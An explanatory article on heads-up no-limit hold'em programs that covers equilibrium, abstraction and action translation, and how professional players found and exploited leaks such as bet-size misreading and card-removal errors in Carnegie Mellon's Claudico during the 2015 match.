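# How professional poker players searched for exploitable leaks in heads-up no-limit poker programs

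## The game, the programs and what counts as a leak

Heads-up no-limit hold'em is the two-player form of Texas hold'em poker in which a player may bet any number of chips up to their whole stack. Since 2007 researchers have entered programs for it in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where programs play one another. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have also twice put their own programs against four professionals who specialise in the game. In 2015 the professionals beat the program Claudico over 80,000 hands. In 2017 a team with two of the same players lost heavily to its successor, Libratus, over 120,000 hands. Both teams looked for leaks, which are recurring mistakes in a strategy that an opponent can profit from if they know about them. Judging whether skilled people reliably find a program's leaks is harder than the two results suggest, and requires some terms from poker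 and game theory.

### A hand and what it costs

In both matches, the forced opening bets, called blinds, were 50 and 100 chips, and each player began every hand with 20,000 chips. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on another program for the same game, gives the rules in full. The dealer pays the small blind and the opponent pays the big blind. Each receives two private cards. The dealer acts first and may fold, giving up the pot; call, adding 50 chips to match the big blind; or raise to any whole number of chips from 200 to 20,000. The opponent then chooses among the same kinds of action, and the round continues until one player folds or both have acted and put in equal amounts.

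That opening round is the pre-flop. Three public cards (the flop), which both players can use, are then dealt face up, and a second round of betting follows. Another round of betting follows each of the fourth and fifth public cards (the turn and the river). The dealer acts last in every round after the pre-flop. A player who faces no bet may check, which means passing without betting. If nobody has folded by the end of the river, both players show their private cards, and whoever can make the better five-card hand wins the pot.

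Suppose the dealer raises to 200 and the opponent calls, making the pot 400. On the flop the opponent checks, the dealer bets 200 and the opponent calls, bringing the pot to 800. Both check the turn. On the river the opponent bets 800, the size of the pot, and the dealer folds. The dealer has lost 400 chips and, because the opponent shows no cards, never learns whether the last bet was a bluff.

The players then swap positions and both stacks go back to 20,000, so that every hand is an independent sample of the same game. The stacks are also deep, at 200 big blinds each. People usually consider 100 normal, according to Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*. A player can therefore lose a lot of chips by badly misjudging one hand.

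Researchers state results in mbb/hand, the average number of thousandths of a big blind won or lost per hand. Some papers call the same unit mbb/game. Poker players count big blinds per 100 hands, and 1 big blind per 100 hands equals 10 mbb/hand. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015), written by one of Claudico's three creators, reports that the professionals won 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands in their match against the program. That is an average of 9.16 chips, or 0.0916 of a big blind, per hand, which is about 92 mbb/hand.

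Moravčík and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a professional should aim to win at least 50 mbb/hand. A player who immediately folds every hand loses an average of 750 mbb/hand, because they alternate between losing 1,000 mbb in the big blind and 500 mbb in the small blind. Any strategy that loses more than 750 mbb/hand is therefore worse than always folding.

### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

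In this report, a strategy gives the probability of each possible action at every decision point, which is a combination of the player's own cards, the public cards and the betting so far. The best response to a strategy is the counter-strategy that wins the most against it, calculated with full knowledge of that strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

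In a two-player game where one side's winnings are the other side's losses, an equilibrium strategy secures at least a fixed average result whatever the opponent does. That result differs by position. For limit hold'em, the simpler version with fixed bet sizes, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* that the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/hand under perfect play. This advantage cancels out when the players alternate positions, so an equilibrium player cannot lose on average. Exploitability is how much more a strategy loses to its best response than an equilibrium strategy would.

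A small game from *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (Ganzfried and Chiswick, 2019) illustrates the definitions. The pot holds 100 chips, and the bettor can either check or make one final bet of exactly 100. The bettor has a very strong hand half the time and a very weak hand the other half. The caller always has a middling hand, which beats the weak hand and loses to the strong one. If the bettor checks, the higher hand wins the pot. In equilibrium, the bettor bets every strong hand and bluffs with half of the weak ones, and the caller calls half the time.

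Each player's strategy makes the other player indifferent. A bluff of size *b* into a pot of size *P* wins *P* when the caller folds and loses *b* when the caller calls. If the caller calls with probability *c*, the bluff earns (1 − *c*)*P* − *cb* on average, which is zero when *c* = *P*/(*P* + *b*), or one half for a pot-sized bet. The caller risks 100 chips to win 200 (the pot plus the bet), so calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. The bettor reaches that proportion by betting 50 strong hands and 25 weak ones over 100 deals.

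The table shows the average number of chips the bettor takes per deal for three ways of bluffing and three ways of answering. The caller gets the rest of the 100 chips.

| Bettor bluffs with | Caller always folds | Caller calls half the time | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 weak hand in 10 | 55 | 75 | 95 |
| 1 weak hand in 2 (equilibrium) | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| every weak hand | 100 | 75 | 50 |

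The bettor in the top row bluffs too rarely, making 50 bets with strong hands and 5 bluffs over 100 deals. A call wins one time in eleven instead of the one in three it needs, so the caller's best response is to fold the middling hand every time. This raises the caller's average from 25 chips to 45. The shortage of bluffs is the leak, and the 20 chips the bettor gives away are the strategy's exploitability. If every hand reached this situation, with a big blind of 100, the leak would be worth 200 mbb/hand.

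Equilibrium play protects the person who uses it, but a caller who sticks to it and calls half the time gains nothing from the bettor's mistake, because the bettor still takes 75 chips. To profit from the mistake, the caller has to leave the equilibrium, which creates a leak in the caller's own play. A bettor who notices that every bet now wins can bluff with every weak hand and take all 100 chips, leaving the caller with nothing instead of 25. So the caller gains 20 chips a deal if the bettor keeps making the mistake, but loses 25 if the bettor adjusts.

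In real poker the caller also holds some strong hands, and the response is less extreme but carries the same risk. Ganzfried notes that against an opponent who never bluffs, a player folds everything except the hands that beat half of those the opponent bets for value. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried 2022) repeats the usual advice to start from an equilibrium strategy and deviate only when confident of exploiting the opponent. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm 2018), the paper on Libratus, gives the same risk as the reason for building a program that, to a first approximation, did not try to exploit its opponents.

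### Why programs solve a smaller game

A program that played an equilibrium of the full game would have no leaks, but the game is too large for anyone to compute one. Johanson counted about 6.4 × 10^161 decision points at the stakes of the two matches, mostly because players can bet any amount. The competition's 2009 game also had stacks of 200 big blinds, but with blinds of 1 and 2 and stacks of 400 chips, it had only about 1.4 × 10^48 decision points. The matches multiplied those chip counts by fifty, which allowed finer bet sizes and added more than a hundred orders of magnitude. Johanson estimated that a standard solution method would need around 10^138 yottabytes of memory for the larger game (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes). Limit hold'em has only about 3.2 × 10^14 decision points, yet Bowling and colleagues needed 900 core-years of computation and about 11 terabytes of disk space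 to get very close to an equilibrium.

Builders of no-limit programs therefore shrank the game first. The smaller version, called an abstraction, groups similar hands and allows only a few bet sizes, typically fractions or multiples of the pot. Brown and Sandholm explain that a king-high flush (five cards of one suit) plays much like a queen-high one, and a bet of 100 chips differs little from a bet of 101. Libratus's abstraction sorted the 55 million possible hands on the turn into 2.5 million groups, and the 2.4 billion on the river into 1.25 million. Programs of this type commonly ended up with roughly 10^14 situations, about the size of limit hold'em.

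The program then plays simulated hands against itself inside the abstraction. At each decision it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than the mix of actions it used, and in later hands it picks actions with high regret more often. Over a very large number of hands, the average of the strategies it has used approaches an equilibrium of the abstraction. Brown and Sandholm call this average strategy a blueprint. During a match, the program finds the group that contains its cards and the abstract betting sequence that best fits the real one, then looks up what to do in the blueprint.

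A blueprint is nearly unexploitable only against opponents who stay within the abstraction, and human opponents have no reason to do that. Errors arise in two places.

One source of leaks is the grouping of hands. A program that puts two hands in the same group has to play them the same way, even where the right play differs. During self-play it learns a compromise between the strategies that suit each hand, and this compromise may suit none of them. Brown and Sandholm note that at the highest level of play, the difference between a king-high and a queen-high flush may decide who wins.

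The other is the missing bet sizes. An opponent can make an off-tree bet, one whose size is not in the abstraction. The blueprint has no strategy for such a bet, so the program must treat it as a bet of some nearby size, which is called action translation. Treating a bet of 101 as 100 is harmless, but the best reply to a bet of 150 is probably quite different from the best reply to either 100 or 200. Adding more sizes narrows these gaps, but the abstraction grows quickly with each one, which leaves less memory for telling hands apart.

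Missing bet sizes are much easier for a human opponent to probe than grouped cards, because the opponent can bet an odd amount and see how the program responds, but can't see how it groups its cards. But Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, attributed considerably more of the exploitability they measured in competition programs to grouped cards than to missing bets. They judged incomplete self-play to be a minor problem, because recent programs had generally come close to equilibrium within their own abstractions.

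### Lost matches, leaks and known leaks

You can't tell from a program's results alone whether it has a leak, because it can lose a match without having one and can win despite having one, whether or not anybody has found it.

Luck can hide which player is better for a very long time. Bowling and colleagues imagined someone playing limit hold'em for 70 years, twelve hours a day at 200 hands an hour, using the perfect counter-strategy against a program with an exploitability of 1 mbb/hand. The program would still have a 1-in-20 chance of being ahead at the end. Over tens of thousands of hands, luck can hide far larger differences in skill.

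Even with luck removed, match results reveal little about a program's leaks, because they depend on how the opponent happens to play. In rock-paper-scissors, as Moravčík and colleagues point out, a player who almost always chooses rock will tie with one who plays the equilibrium of choosing at random. Polaris, a program for limit hold'em, narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008. Limit hold'em is small enough for exact calculation, and Bowling and colleagues report that a best response would have won 235 mbb/hand from that version of Polaris. Their own near-perfect program, Cepheus, is not designed to exploit mistakes and won only about 22, less than a tenth as much. The gap may be much wider in no-limit, where a program could beat every human it played and still have very large leaks. Lisý and Bowling found leading no-limit programs to be exploitable for over 3,000 mbb/hand, four times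 what a player would lose by folding every hand.

A leak loses a program money only if an opponent finds it or stumbles on it. A best response is defined for an opponent who knows the program's whole strategy, including how it would play every hand it might hold. A professional sees only the bets and the cards that both sides show at the end of some hands. When either player folds, the professional doesn't see what the program held. In the bluffing game, once the caller switches to folding every time, he never again sees what the bettor held after a bet, and he could detect a change in the bettor's strategy only from how often the bettor bets. If professionals find nothing, the program may have no large leaks or they may have missed them, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

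## How Claudico interpreted bets it had no plan for

On the first three betting rounds, Claudico looked up its play in a precomputed blueprint. It computed a new strategy during the hand only on the river. When an opponent made an off-tree bet before the river, meaning a size the blueprint didn't include, Claudico responded as if the opponent had made a different bet. Claudico's makers derived their rule for choosing that other bet from game theory, and in a simple model it gives exactly the right calling frequency. But the substitution caused trouble later in the hand, because the program kept playing as if the pot were larger or smaller than it was.

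### From Tartanian7 to Claudico

Claudico was an improved version of Tartanian7, a Carnegie Mellon program that won the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing* (Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) reports that Tartanian7 beat every other entrant, by 479 mbb/hand on average. Its abstraction treated all 169 distinct types of starting hand separately. It then divided the possible flops into 60 families and sorted the players' hands within each family into 500 groups per round. This gave it 30,000 groups on the river, compared with 1.25 million in the later Libratus. The division into families suited Blacklight, the Pittsburgh supercomputer that ran the self-play, because each of 60 linked computers could work on one family without constantly fetching data from the others.

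Claudico had a finer abstraction than Tartanian7, and a separate one for each position at the table. According to *LIFE is NOT Chess*, an article from the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, the computation routinely used eight terabytes of memory. Ganzfried says it took several months on 961 processor cores. Brown and Sandholm's *Claudico* (2015) gives a total of more than a million core-hours.

An algorithm grouped the hands, but people chose the bet sizes. These ranged from a tenth of the pot, in some situations, to all-in, a bet of every remaining chip. Human players mostly bet between half the pot and the whole pot, so the sizes covered more than the usual range, but there were still gaps between them.

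Claudico also departed from its blueprint by dropping actions that had only a small probability in it. The cut-off was higher on later rounds, where self-play had sampled each situation less often. Brown and colleagues found that a related kind of rounding raised Tartanian7's average result against the two strongest programs of 2013 from 20 to 71 mbb/hand. They acknowledged that rounding can increase exploitability, but thought opponents might struggle to take advantage of it in such a complex game. Matches against other programs tested this only weakly, because most of those programs played fixed strategies and did not look for mistakes.

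### Rounding to the nearest size

The simplest form of action translation always treats a bet as the nearest size in the abstraction. Early no-limit programs measured nearness by ratio, so a bet of 20 chips was as far from 10 as from 40. *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* (Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, 2009) measured how much a program could lose by following this rule. The program's abstraction had only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and go all-in. The blinds were 1 and 2 chips, and the stacks were 1,000.

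Suppose each player has put in 2 chips, making a pot of 4, and has 998 left. The rule treats every bet from 3 to 63 chips as a pot-sized bet of 4. If the opponent bets 63 and the program calls, the pot holds 130 chips, but the program plays as if it held 12. On the next round, the rule treats a bet of 349, the smallest that counts as all-in, as a bet of 994 into a pot of 12, so the program folds nearly every hand.

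Schnizlein and colleagues wrote an opponent that used this trick and ignored its cards. It won about 13,500 mbb/hand, eighteen times what a player loses by folding every hand. A second opponent copied the program's strategy and changed only the bet sizes. It made the largest bet that the program would round to the intended size when its hand was in the best quarter, and the smallest such bet otherwise. It won about 2,700 mbb/hand.

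Both opponents needed to know only which bets the program treated alike, not how it played any particular hand. Schnizlein and colleagues had a method that could work this out accurately within 100 hands. The winner of the previous year's computer competition had used the same rounding rule. It beat all the other programs despite having a very large leak that a purpose-built test could find in minutes.

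Schnizlein and colleagues proposed choosing at random between the two neighbouring sizes, with the closer one more likely. The opponent that ignored its cards now lost about 2,800 mbb/hand, but the one that varied its bet sizes still won 750 mbb/hand, as much as if the program had folded every hand. The researchers also tested the random rule in Leduc hold'em, a six-card game small enough to compute exact best responses. The rule lowered exploitability in both positions for all eight lists of bet sizes they tested, but a sizeable part of the loss remained. With the same four actions as before, exploitability fell from 1.44 to 0.92 chips a hand in one position and only from 1.04 to 0.93 in the other.

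### The pseudo-harmonic formula

Claudico also chose at random, but with different probabilities. Let *x* be the opponent's bet, *A* the nearest smaller size in the abstraction and *B* the nearest larger one, all as fractions of the pot. The program treats the bet as *A* with probability

*f*(*x*) = (*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / ((*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*))

and as *B* otherwise. This is the pseudo-harmonic mapping, which Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces* (2013), published two years before the match.

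Ganzfried works through a bet of 100 into a pot of 500, where the nearest options are a check and a quarter-pot bet. Here *x* = 0.2, *A* = 0 and *B* = 0.25, so *f* = 0.05 / (0.25 × 1.2) = 1/6. Claudico treats the bet as a check one-sixth of the time and as a quarter-pot bet the rest of the time. For a bet of 0.7 of the pot between options of 0.5 and 1, Claudico treats the bet as half the pot with probability (0.3 × 1.5) / (0.5 × 1.7), or about 53%, and otherwise as the whole pot.

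The reason for these particular probabilities lies in the bluffing game, where bluffs break even if the caller calls a bet of *x* pots with probability 1/(1 + *x*). A program that treats the bet as *A* calls with probability 1/(1 + *A*), and one that treats it as *B* calls with probability 1/(1 + *B*). Its average calling frequency is therefore

*f*/(1 + *A*) + (1 − *f*)/(1 + *B*) = ((*B* − *x*) + (*x* − *A*)) / ((*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*)) = 1/(1 + *x*).

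In the 0.7-pot example, the program calls 67% of the time when it treats the bet as half the pot and 50% when it treats it as the whole pot. The weighted average is 59%, or 1/1.7. No other choice of *f* gives the right average, so within this model a bettor gains nothing by picking an odd size.

The older rules give the wrong calling frequency, sometimes by a lot. The table gives the average calling frequency in the same model for three bets. The first falls between the abstraction's bets of 0.5 and 1 pot, and the other two fall between its bets of 1 pot and all-in (here 19 pots). The linear rule chooses between the two sizes in proportion to how close the bet is to each.

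| Rule | Bet of 0.7 pot | Bet of 3 pots | Bet of 10 pots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest size by ratio | 67% | 50% | 5% |
| Linear | 60% | 45% | 28% |
| Random rule of Schnizlein and colleagues | 59% | 38% | 9% |
| Pseudo-harmonic | 59% | 25% | 9% |
| Needed to make bluffs break even | 59% | 25% | 9% |

An opponent should bluff less where a program calls too often and more where it calls too rarely. Under the nearest-size rule, a program makes both mistakes at almost the same bet size. The boundary between 0.5 and 1 times the pot is about 0.707, so the program calls a bet of 0.70 of the pot 67% of the time but a bet of 0.71 only 50% of the time. An opponent can therefore bet 0.70 with strong hands and 0.71 with bluffs, and each bluff earns about 0.145 of the pot on average instead of nothing.

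*Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) lists five properties that a translation rule should have. A bet that is already in the abstraction should be treated as that bet, and a larger bet should be less likely to be treated as the smaller option. Multiplying all the amounts by the same factor should not change the probabilities. The probabilities should also vary smoothly, both with the opponent's bet and with the sizes in the abstraction. None of the rules that researchers had seriously proposed before met all five conditions. The conditions alone do not make a rule safe, since the linear rule meets them and is still highly exploitable, as its responses to very large bets show.

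Most leading competition teams had adopted the pseudo-harmonic formula by the time of the match. But Sandholm, who had helped devise it, still called action translation a significant weakness and wrote that clever bet sizing made even the best no-limit programs highly exploitable.

### The pot size the program remembers

The bluffing game ends with the call, so balance there covers only the immediate response to a bet. A real hand may have two or three rounds left. Suppose the pot is 1,000 chips, the opponent bets 700 and the program calls. The pot is now 2,400, but the program continues with a strategy for a pot of 2,000 if it treated the bet as half the pot, or 3,000 if it treated the bet as the whole pot.

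In the simple model, the program has the wrong pot size in every hand it continues after calling, although the two errors average out. It plays 60% of these hands as if the pot were 2,000 and 40% as if it were 3,000, which averages to the correct 2,400. Both errors can still lose chips, because the program loses chips whether it folds when it should call or calls when it should fold.

Wider gaps do more damage. *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) describes a pot of 5,000 with 17,500 left in each stack and an abstraction that allows only bets of 5,000 and 17,500. The opponent bets 10,000. 40% of the time, the formula treats this bet as 5,000. If the program calls in that case, it plays on as if the pot held 15,000 with 12,500 left in each stack, when the pot actually holds 25,000 with 7,500 left in each.

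Say the opponent now bets the last 7,500. Calling costs 7,500 and makes the final pot 40,000, so it is profitable with any hand that wins more than 19% of the time. The program's stored answer is for a bet of 12,500 into 15,000, where a call needs to win 31% of the time. It therefore tends to fold hands that win between 19% and 31% of the time, which makes bluffing against it profitable. The same error distorts the program's own bluffs. When it bets its remaining chips, it overestimates how often the opponent will fold, because the opponent is getting very good odds to call.

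Researchers call this mismatch between the true pot and the pot assumed in the program's plan the off-tree problem. Ganzfried points out that it can grow as the hand goes on, because the program may bet two-thirds of the true pot while following a plan that assumed a bet of two-thirds of a different pot.

The blueprint has plans for what follows *A* and *B* but none for what follows *x*, so a better formula can only change how often the program uses each wrong plan.

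Adding bet sizes makes the errors smaller but leaves less memory for telling hands apart. Tartanian7's betting tree already had about 6.1 million points before counting the cards. Sandholm notes that a finer abstraction can also produce a strategy that does worse in the full game, since a real opponent may still play outside it, although finer abstractions had generally done better in large poker games. In their 2013 paper, Ganzfried and Sandholm found cases where a program improved when they replaced the best bet sizes in its abstraction with worse ones.

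Some programs, including versions from the University of Alberta, tried another remedy, choosing their next bet to bring the pot back to a size the abstraction contained. This corrects the program's record of the pot but forces it to make a bet it would otherwise have avoided.

### Solving the river afresh

Claudico's last-round solver did correct the pot. When a hand reached the river, the program solved the remaining betting as a separate small game instead of following its blueprint. According to Ganzfried and Sandholm, the solver first estimates which cards each player is likely to hold. With five public cards showing, there are 1,081 possible two-card hands, and for each one the solver looks up how likely the blueprint was to play those cards the way they have been played so far. It then combines the two players' probabilities and rules out any pair of hands that share a card.

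Next the solver works out how often each hand would beat the opponent's likely hands, and groups hands with similar chances. It then takes a list of bet sizes prepared in advance for the actual pot and stacks, and computes an exact equilibrium of the resulting game. In one worked example, this took about seven seconds. The solver chose among nine first actions, from a check to an all-in bet, and sorted one player's hands into 38 groups and the other's into 35.

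This calculation uses the true pot and stack sizes. In the earlier case, a program that had been playing as if the pot held 15,000 would solve the river with the correct 25,000. The solver also helped against ordinary opponents. On hands that reached the river, it improved a version of Tartanian7 by 87 ± 50 mbb/hand against Hyperborean and 29 ± 25 mbb/hand against Slumbot, the two strongest programs of 2013.

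The solver did not remove every effect of an earlier misreading, because its estimate of the opponent's cards still came from the blueprint and the translated bets. If Claudico had treated a bet of 0.7 times the pot as a half-pot bet, the solver started from the hands with which the blueprint would have bet half the pot. It also assumed that the human had played like the blueprint up to that point.

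Even when those assumptions are correct, the method has no general guarantee. Ganzfried and Sandholm illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If the solver assumes that the first player chooses at random, every reply by the second player does equally well, so it may have the second player always play rock, which a real opponent could beat by switching to paper.

Claudico could not correct its figure for the pot size before the river, and only about a quarter of hands in tests got that far. An opponent could bet an amount Claudico had no plan for, before or on the flop, and then go all-in on the turn while the program was still using the wrong figure. In the 2015 match, Claudico folded two good hands after misreading raises in this way, one before the flop and one on the turn.

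## What four professionals found in Claudico in 2015

Claudico played Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les from 24 April to 8 May 2015 at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh. All four were among the world's ten best players of the heads-up game. Each played 20,000 hands, and together they finished 732,713 chips ahead. They found real mistakes, and the program's developers later traced some of them in its logs. But limping and making enormous bets, the two habits that looked strangest to the players, seem to have won chips for the program.

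### The match and the argument over a tie

The organisers reduced the effect of luck by dealing every hand twice. Polk was paired with Les, and Kim with Li. Claudico played Les with the cards Polk held against it, and Les played with the cards Claudico held against Polk. In Ganzfried's example, one player wins 5,000 chips with a pair of aces against the program's kings, but his partner loses 10,000 with the kings against the program's aces, so the program has played the deal better. The partners sat in separate rooms so that they couldn't compare cards during play.

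The players did not keep the chips they won. They divided $100,000 from the casino and Microsoft Research, by a formula that gave each of them $10,000 and split the other $60,000 according to how far each finished above the lowest scorer:

pay = 10,000 + 60,000 × (own result − lowest result) / (sum of the three higher results − 3 × lowest result)

The chip totals in the table come from *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), a press release from the university and the casino. The payments come from the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Man bests machine in two-week poker tourney at Rivers Casino*.

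| Player | Partner | Chips won | mbb/hand | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Kim | +529,033 | +265 | $44,676 |
| Polk | Les | +213,671 | +107 | $26,734 |
| Kim | Li | +70,491 | +35 | $18,589 |
| Les | Polk | −80,482 | −40 | $10,000 |
| All four | | +732,713 | +91.6 | |

Because the cards were mirrored within each pair, the pairs' results are more informative than the individual results. Li and Kim won about 150 mbb/hand between them, and Polk and Les won about 33. Les's loss is poor evidence that he played worse than Polk, since he may have had the worse side of their shared deals.

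Tuomas Sandholm, who led Claudico's development, called the result a statistical tie. Ganzfried reports that the margin was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. If the two sides had been equally good, luck would have produced a margin this large between 5% and 10% of the time. Sandholm also pointed out that the players' lead was less than half of one percent of the 170 million chips bet. But whether luck could explain the lead depends on how widely results vary from hand to hand, not on the total amount bet.

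Polk agreed that the match had been fairly close but said the humans had the edge. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros*, that he doubted the researchers would have called it a tie if they had been ahead. He has a point, because the best single estimate is still that the humans were better by about 92 mbb/hand, even though the result missed the 95% threshold. Top professionals have beaten one another by more. Ganzfried notes that Kim had won a 15,000-hand challenge against Nick Frame by 139 mbb/hand, and that Polk had won one of the same length against Ben Sulsky by 247.

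The argument over statistical significance concerns the total score and does not settle whether Claudico had any particular leak. A single hand can reveal a leak if the developers can look up why the program acted as it did.

### How the players searched

Before the match, the players had a chance to watch Tartanian7, Claudico's predecessor. During the match, they played about 1,500 hands a day, from eleven in the morning until ten at night. The Los Angeles Times reports that on many nights they then spent several hours searching the day's hands for leaks. Polk told Walters and Watts (2015), in *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point of "Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence"*, that he made a note whenever the program did something he didn't expect, such as betting all-in with a ten and a five of different suits, a very poor hand.

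Under the pay formula, one player's extra winnings reduced everyone else's share of the $60,000, so the players had a reason not to help one another. But Les describes a joint effort in *Jason Les* (Pempus, 2015), an interview for Card Player magazine.

The mirrored deals also gave the players a way to learn what the program had folded. Each partner had held the cards that the program held against the other, so two partners who compared a deal in the evening could work out the program's hand even when nobody had shown any cards. Neither Les nor Ganzfried mentions the players doing this, but it would have made their nightly study far more informative than a professional's usual review of a session, in which the opponent's folded cards remain unknown.

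Les told Pempus that the whole approach depended on Claudico not adjusting to its opponents, so the players could repeat a trick for as long as it worked. He said their style "got really crazy", with odd bet sizes wherever they had found that the program responded badly to them. In a later email quoted in Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI*, he added that a player facing a computer needn't care how ridiculous the strategy looks. A strange bet could still lose chips if it didn't exploit a real leak.

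The program also changed during the match. The university's supercomputer kept refining the blueprint throughout, and according to *Poker Pros School Computer on No-Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015), the developers tried different versions of some of its modules. The program wasn't adapting to any particular player, but these changes meant that a leak the players found in the first week might have disappeared by the second without either side noticing.

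Claudico was also hard to read. It bet every amount with a balanced mixture of strong and weak hands, so the size of a bet revealed little about its hand. Les said it would sometimes check the best possible hand until the river and then go all-in, which a human would hardly ever do. Professionals are used to ruling out hands that no sensible player would have played that way, but they could not do so against Claudico. Its developers were often just as puzzled. The strategy took up about two terabytes, far more than they could analyse, so they had no list of its leaks to compare with what the players found.

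When Sandholm invited the players to dinner after the match, Li joked that the researchers wanted to learn how to improve the program, and said the players couldn't share much because they might be coming back. The leaks described below are the ones the players chose to talk about or the developers noticed themselves, so there may have been others.

### Two folds caused by the wrong pot size

Poker enthusiasts also followed the match through an online stream. A thread about it on the Two Plus Two poker forum had more than 1,600 posts by that September. Ganzfried discusses three hands that posters there had singled out, and in two of them Claudico folded because of action translation.

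In one of these hands, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit and folded before the flop with about half its stack already in the pot. Its opponent had a pair of nines. Ganzfried says Claudico needed to win only about 25% of the time to justify a call, and ace-four wins about 33% of the time against nines. The program had treated a raise as smaller than it was, so it was following a plan for having put in around 7,000 chips when it had put in close to 10,000.

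That difference changed how often a call had to win, assuming that the opponent had gone all-in. With 10,000 chips already in, a call costs another 10,000 and creates a pot of 40,000, so it breaks even if it wins 25% of the time. With only 7,000 in, a call costs 13,000 for the same final pot and has to win 32.5% of the time. At that price, ace-four roughly breaks even against nines and does much worse if the opponent might have a pair of aces. Folding was therefore reasonable for the planned pot but wrong for the real one, where it gave up about 3,200 chips on average against the nines.

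The other fold cost Claudico much more. It held a king and a ten, one of which paired the highest card on the board. Three of the public cards were diamonds and Claudico's king was a diamond, so one more would have given it a flush. The opponent held the ace of diamonds and a two, which was the worse hand at that point but could draw to a better flush. The opponent went all-in on the turn, and Claudico folded with about three-quarters of its stack already in the pot.

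Calling would have cost Claudico about 5,000 chips for a final pot of 40,000, so it needed to win only one time in eight to break even. Unless a straight was also possible, the opponent could get ahead only with one of the eight remaining diamonds or three remaining aces, out of 44 unseen cards. Claudico would have won about three times in four, so folding cost it about 25,000 chips on average.

This mistake began on the flop, when the opponent raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in Claudico's abstraction. The next option below that was a call. Translation had about a 3% chance of treating the raise as a call, and did so in this hand. From then on, Claudico's play was based on a much smaller pot than the real one.

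Ganzfried doesn't give the size of the raise, but the translation formula shows that it could have been only slightly below the smallest raise in the abstraction. If that smallest raise had been half the pot, a raise of 48% of the pot would have had a 3% chance of being treated as a call. Someone trying to cause the error would choose a smaller raise, since the chance would be 40% at a quarter of the pot, although the program's figure for the pot would then be less inaccurate.

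After the match, Ganzfried and Polk went through the logs of both hands together. They agreed that each fold would have been reasonable at the pot size used in the program's plan but was a major mistake given the real pot. This is the best-documented leak of the match because the developers could see the exact translation that caused each fold. Ganzfried writes that Polk seemed to regard it as Claudico's biggest weakness, both in an interview after the match and in later conversations.

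It is unclear how much Claudico lost overall through such folds, because Ganzfried does not say how many there were. The professionals' whole margin was equivalent to the losses from about 30 folds like the one with king-ten, or about 230 like the one with ace-four. He describes both as low-probability errors that could add up against people who knew about them and were trying to cause them. Les's account fits this, since he told Pempus that the players exploited how the program rounded bet sizes.

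### Enormous bets with the wrong bluffs

Claudico sometimes bet many times the size of the pot. Polk told the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center that the program was "extremely aggressive". He said that no person would bet $19,000 to win a $700 pot. Les thought people avoid such bets partly because they are hard to balance. A human tends to make them too often as bluffs or too often with strong hands. Les also pointed out that professionals rarely play online with stacks as deep as those in this match.

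A very large bet can be correct. In the bluffing game with the 100-chip pot, a bet of ten times the pot would raise the bettor's equilibrium average from 75 chips to about 95. Ganzfried cites Jerrod Ankenman and Bill Chen's proof that in a game of this kind the best bet is the whole stack, however large.

The hard part is choosing which weak hands to bluff with. In the third hand from the forum, Claudico bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of about 1,700. Three of the public cards were spades, and the program had a very weak hand with no spade. A bluff of that size makes money only if the opponent folds more than about 92% of the time, so even a small change in the number of hands that might call matters. The program's own cards affect that number, because the opponent can't be holding them. Players call this effect card removal, and they call a card that rules out strong hands a blocker.

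Ganzfried illustrates it with a board of the jack, ten and four of spades, the king of clubs and the queen of hearts. No hand is weaker on that board than the three and two of clubs or the three of spades and two of clubs. But holding the three of spades rules out two of the 17 ace-high and king-high flushes the opponent could have. Suppose the opponent calls a bet of 19,000 chips only with those flushes, which is just often enough for a bluff with the three and two of clubs to break even. The same bluff with the three of spades and two of clubs then makes about 200 chips on average.

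Claudico's river solver grouped hands by their chances of winning. These two hands almost never win, so both fell into the bottom group and the program played them identically. This matters less for smaller bets, because the opponent calls with many more kinds of hand and a single card rules out a smaller share of them.

Les exploited the flaw when he faced Claudico's bets. If a bet represented the best possible flush and Les held the ace of that suit, he knew the program couldn't have that flush, so he could call with much weaker hands than usual. Suppose that on the same board the program bets 19,000 chips with the 17 high flushes and with 16 bluffs that contain no spade. An opponent with no relevant card roughly breaks even by calling. If the opponent holds the ace of spades, nine of the flushes are impossible but all 16 bluffs remain, so two-thirds of the bets are bluffs and a call makes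 about 7,500 chips on average. A better-designed strategy would do more of its bluffing with high spades, so that the opponent's ace would also rule out many of the bluffs.

Les said that catching bluffs in this way was "the big deal" and had decided some very big pots. He also bluffed the program when he held a blocker. He thought this might have made it fold some better hands, but he was less sure about it. After the match, Sandholm also named card removal as one of the program's weaknesses.

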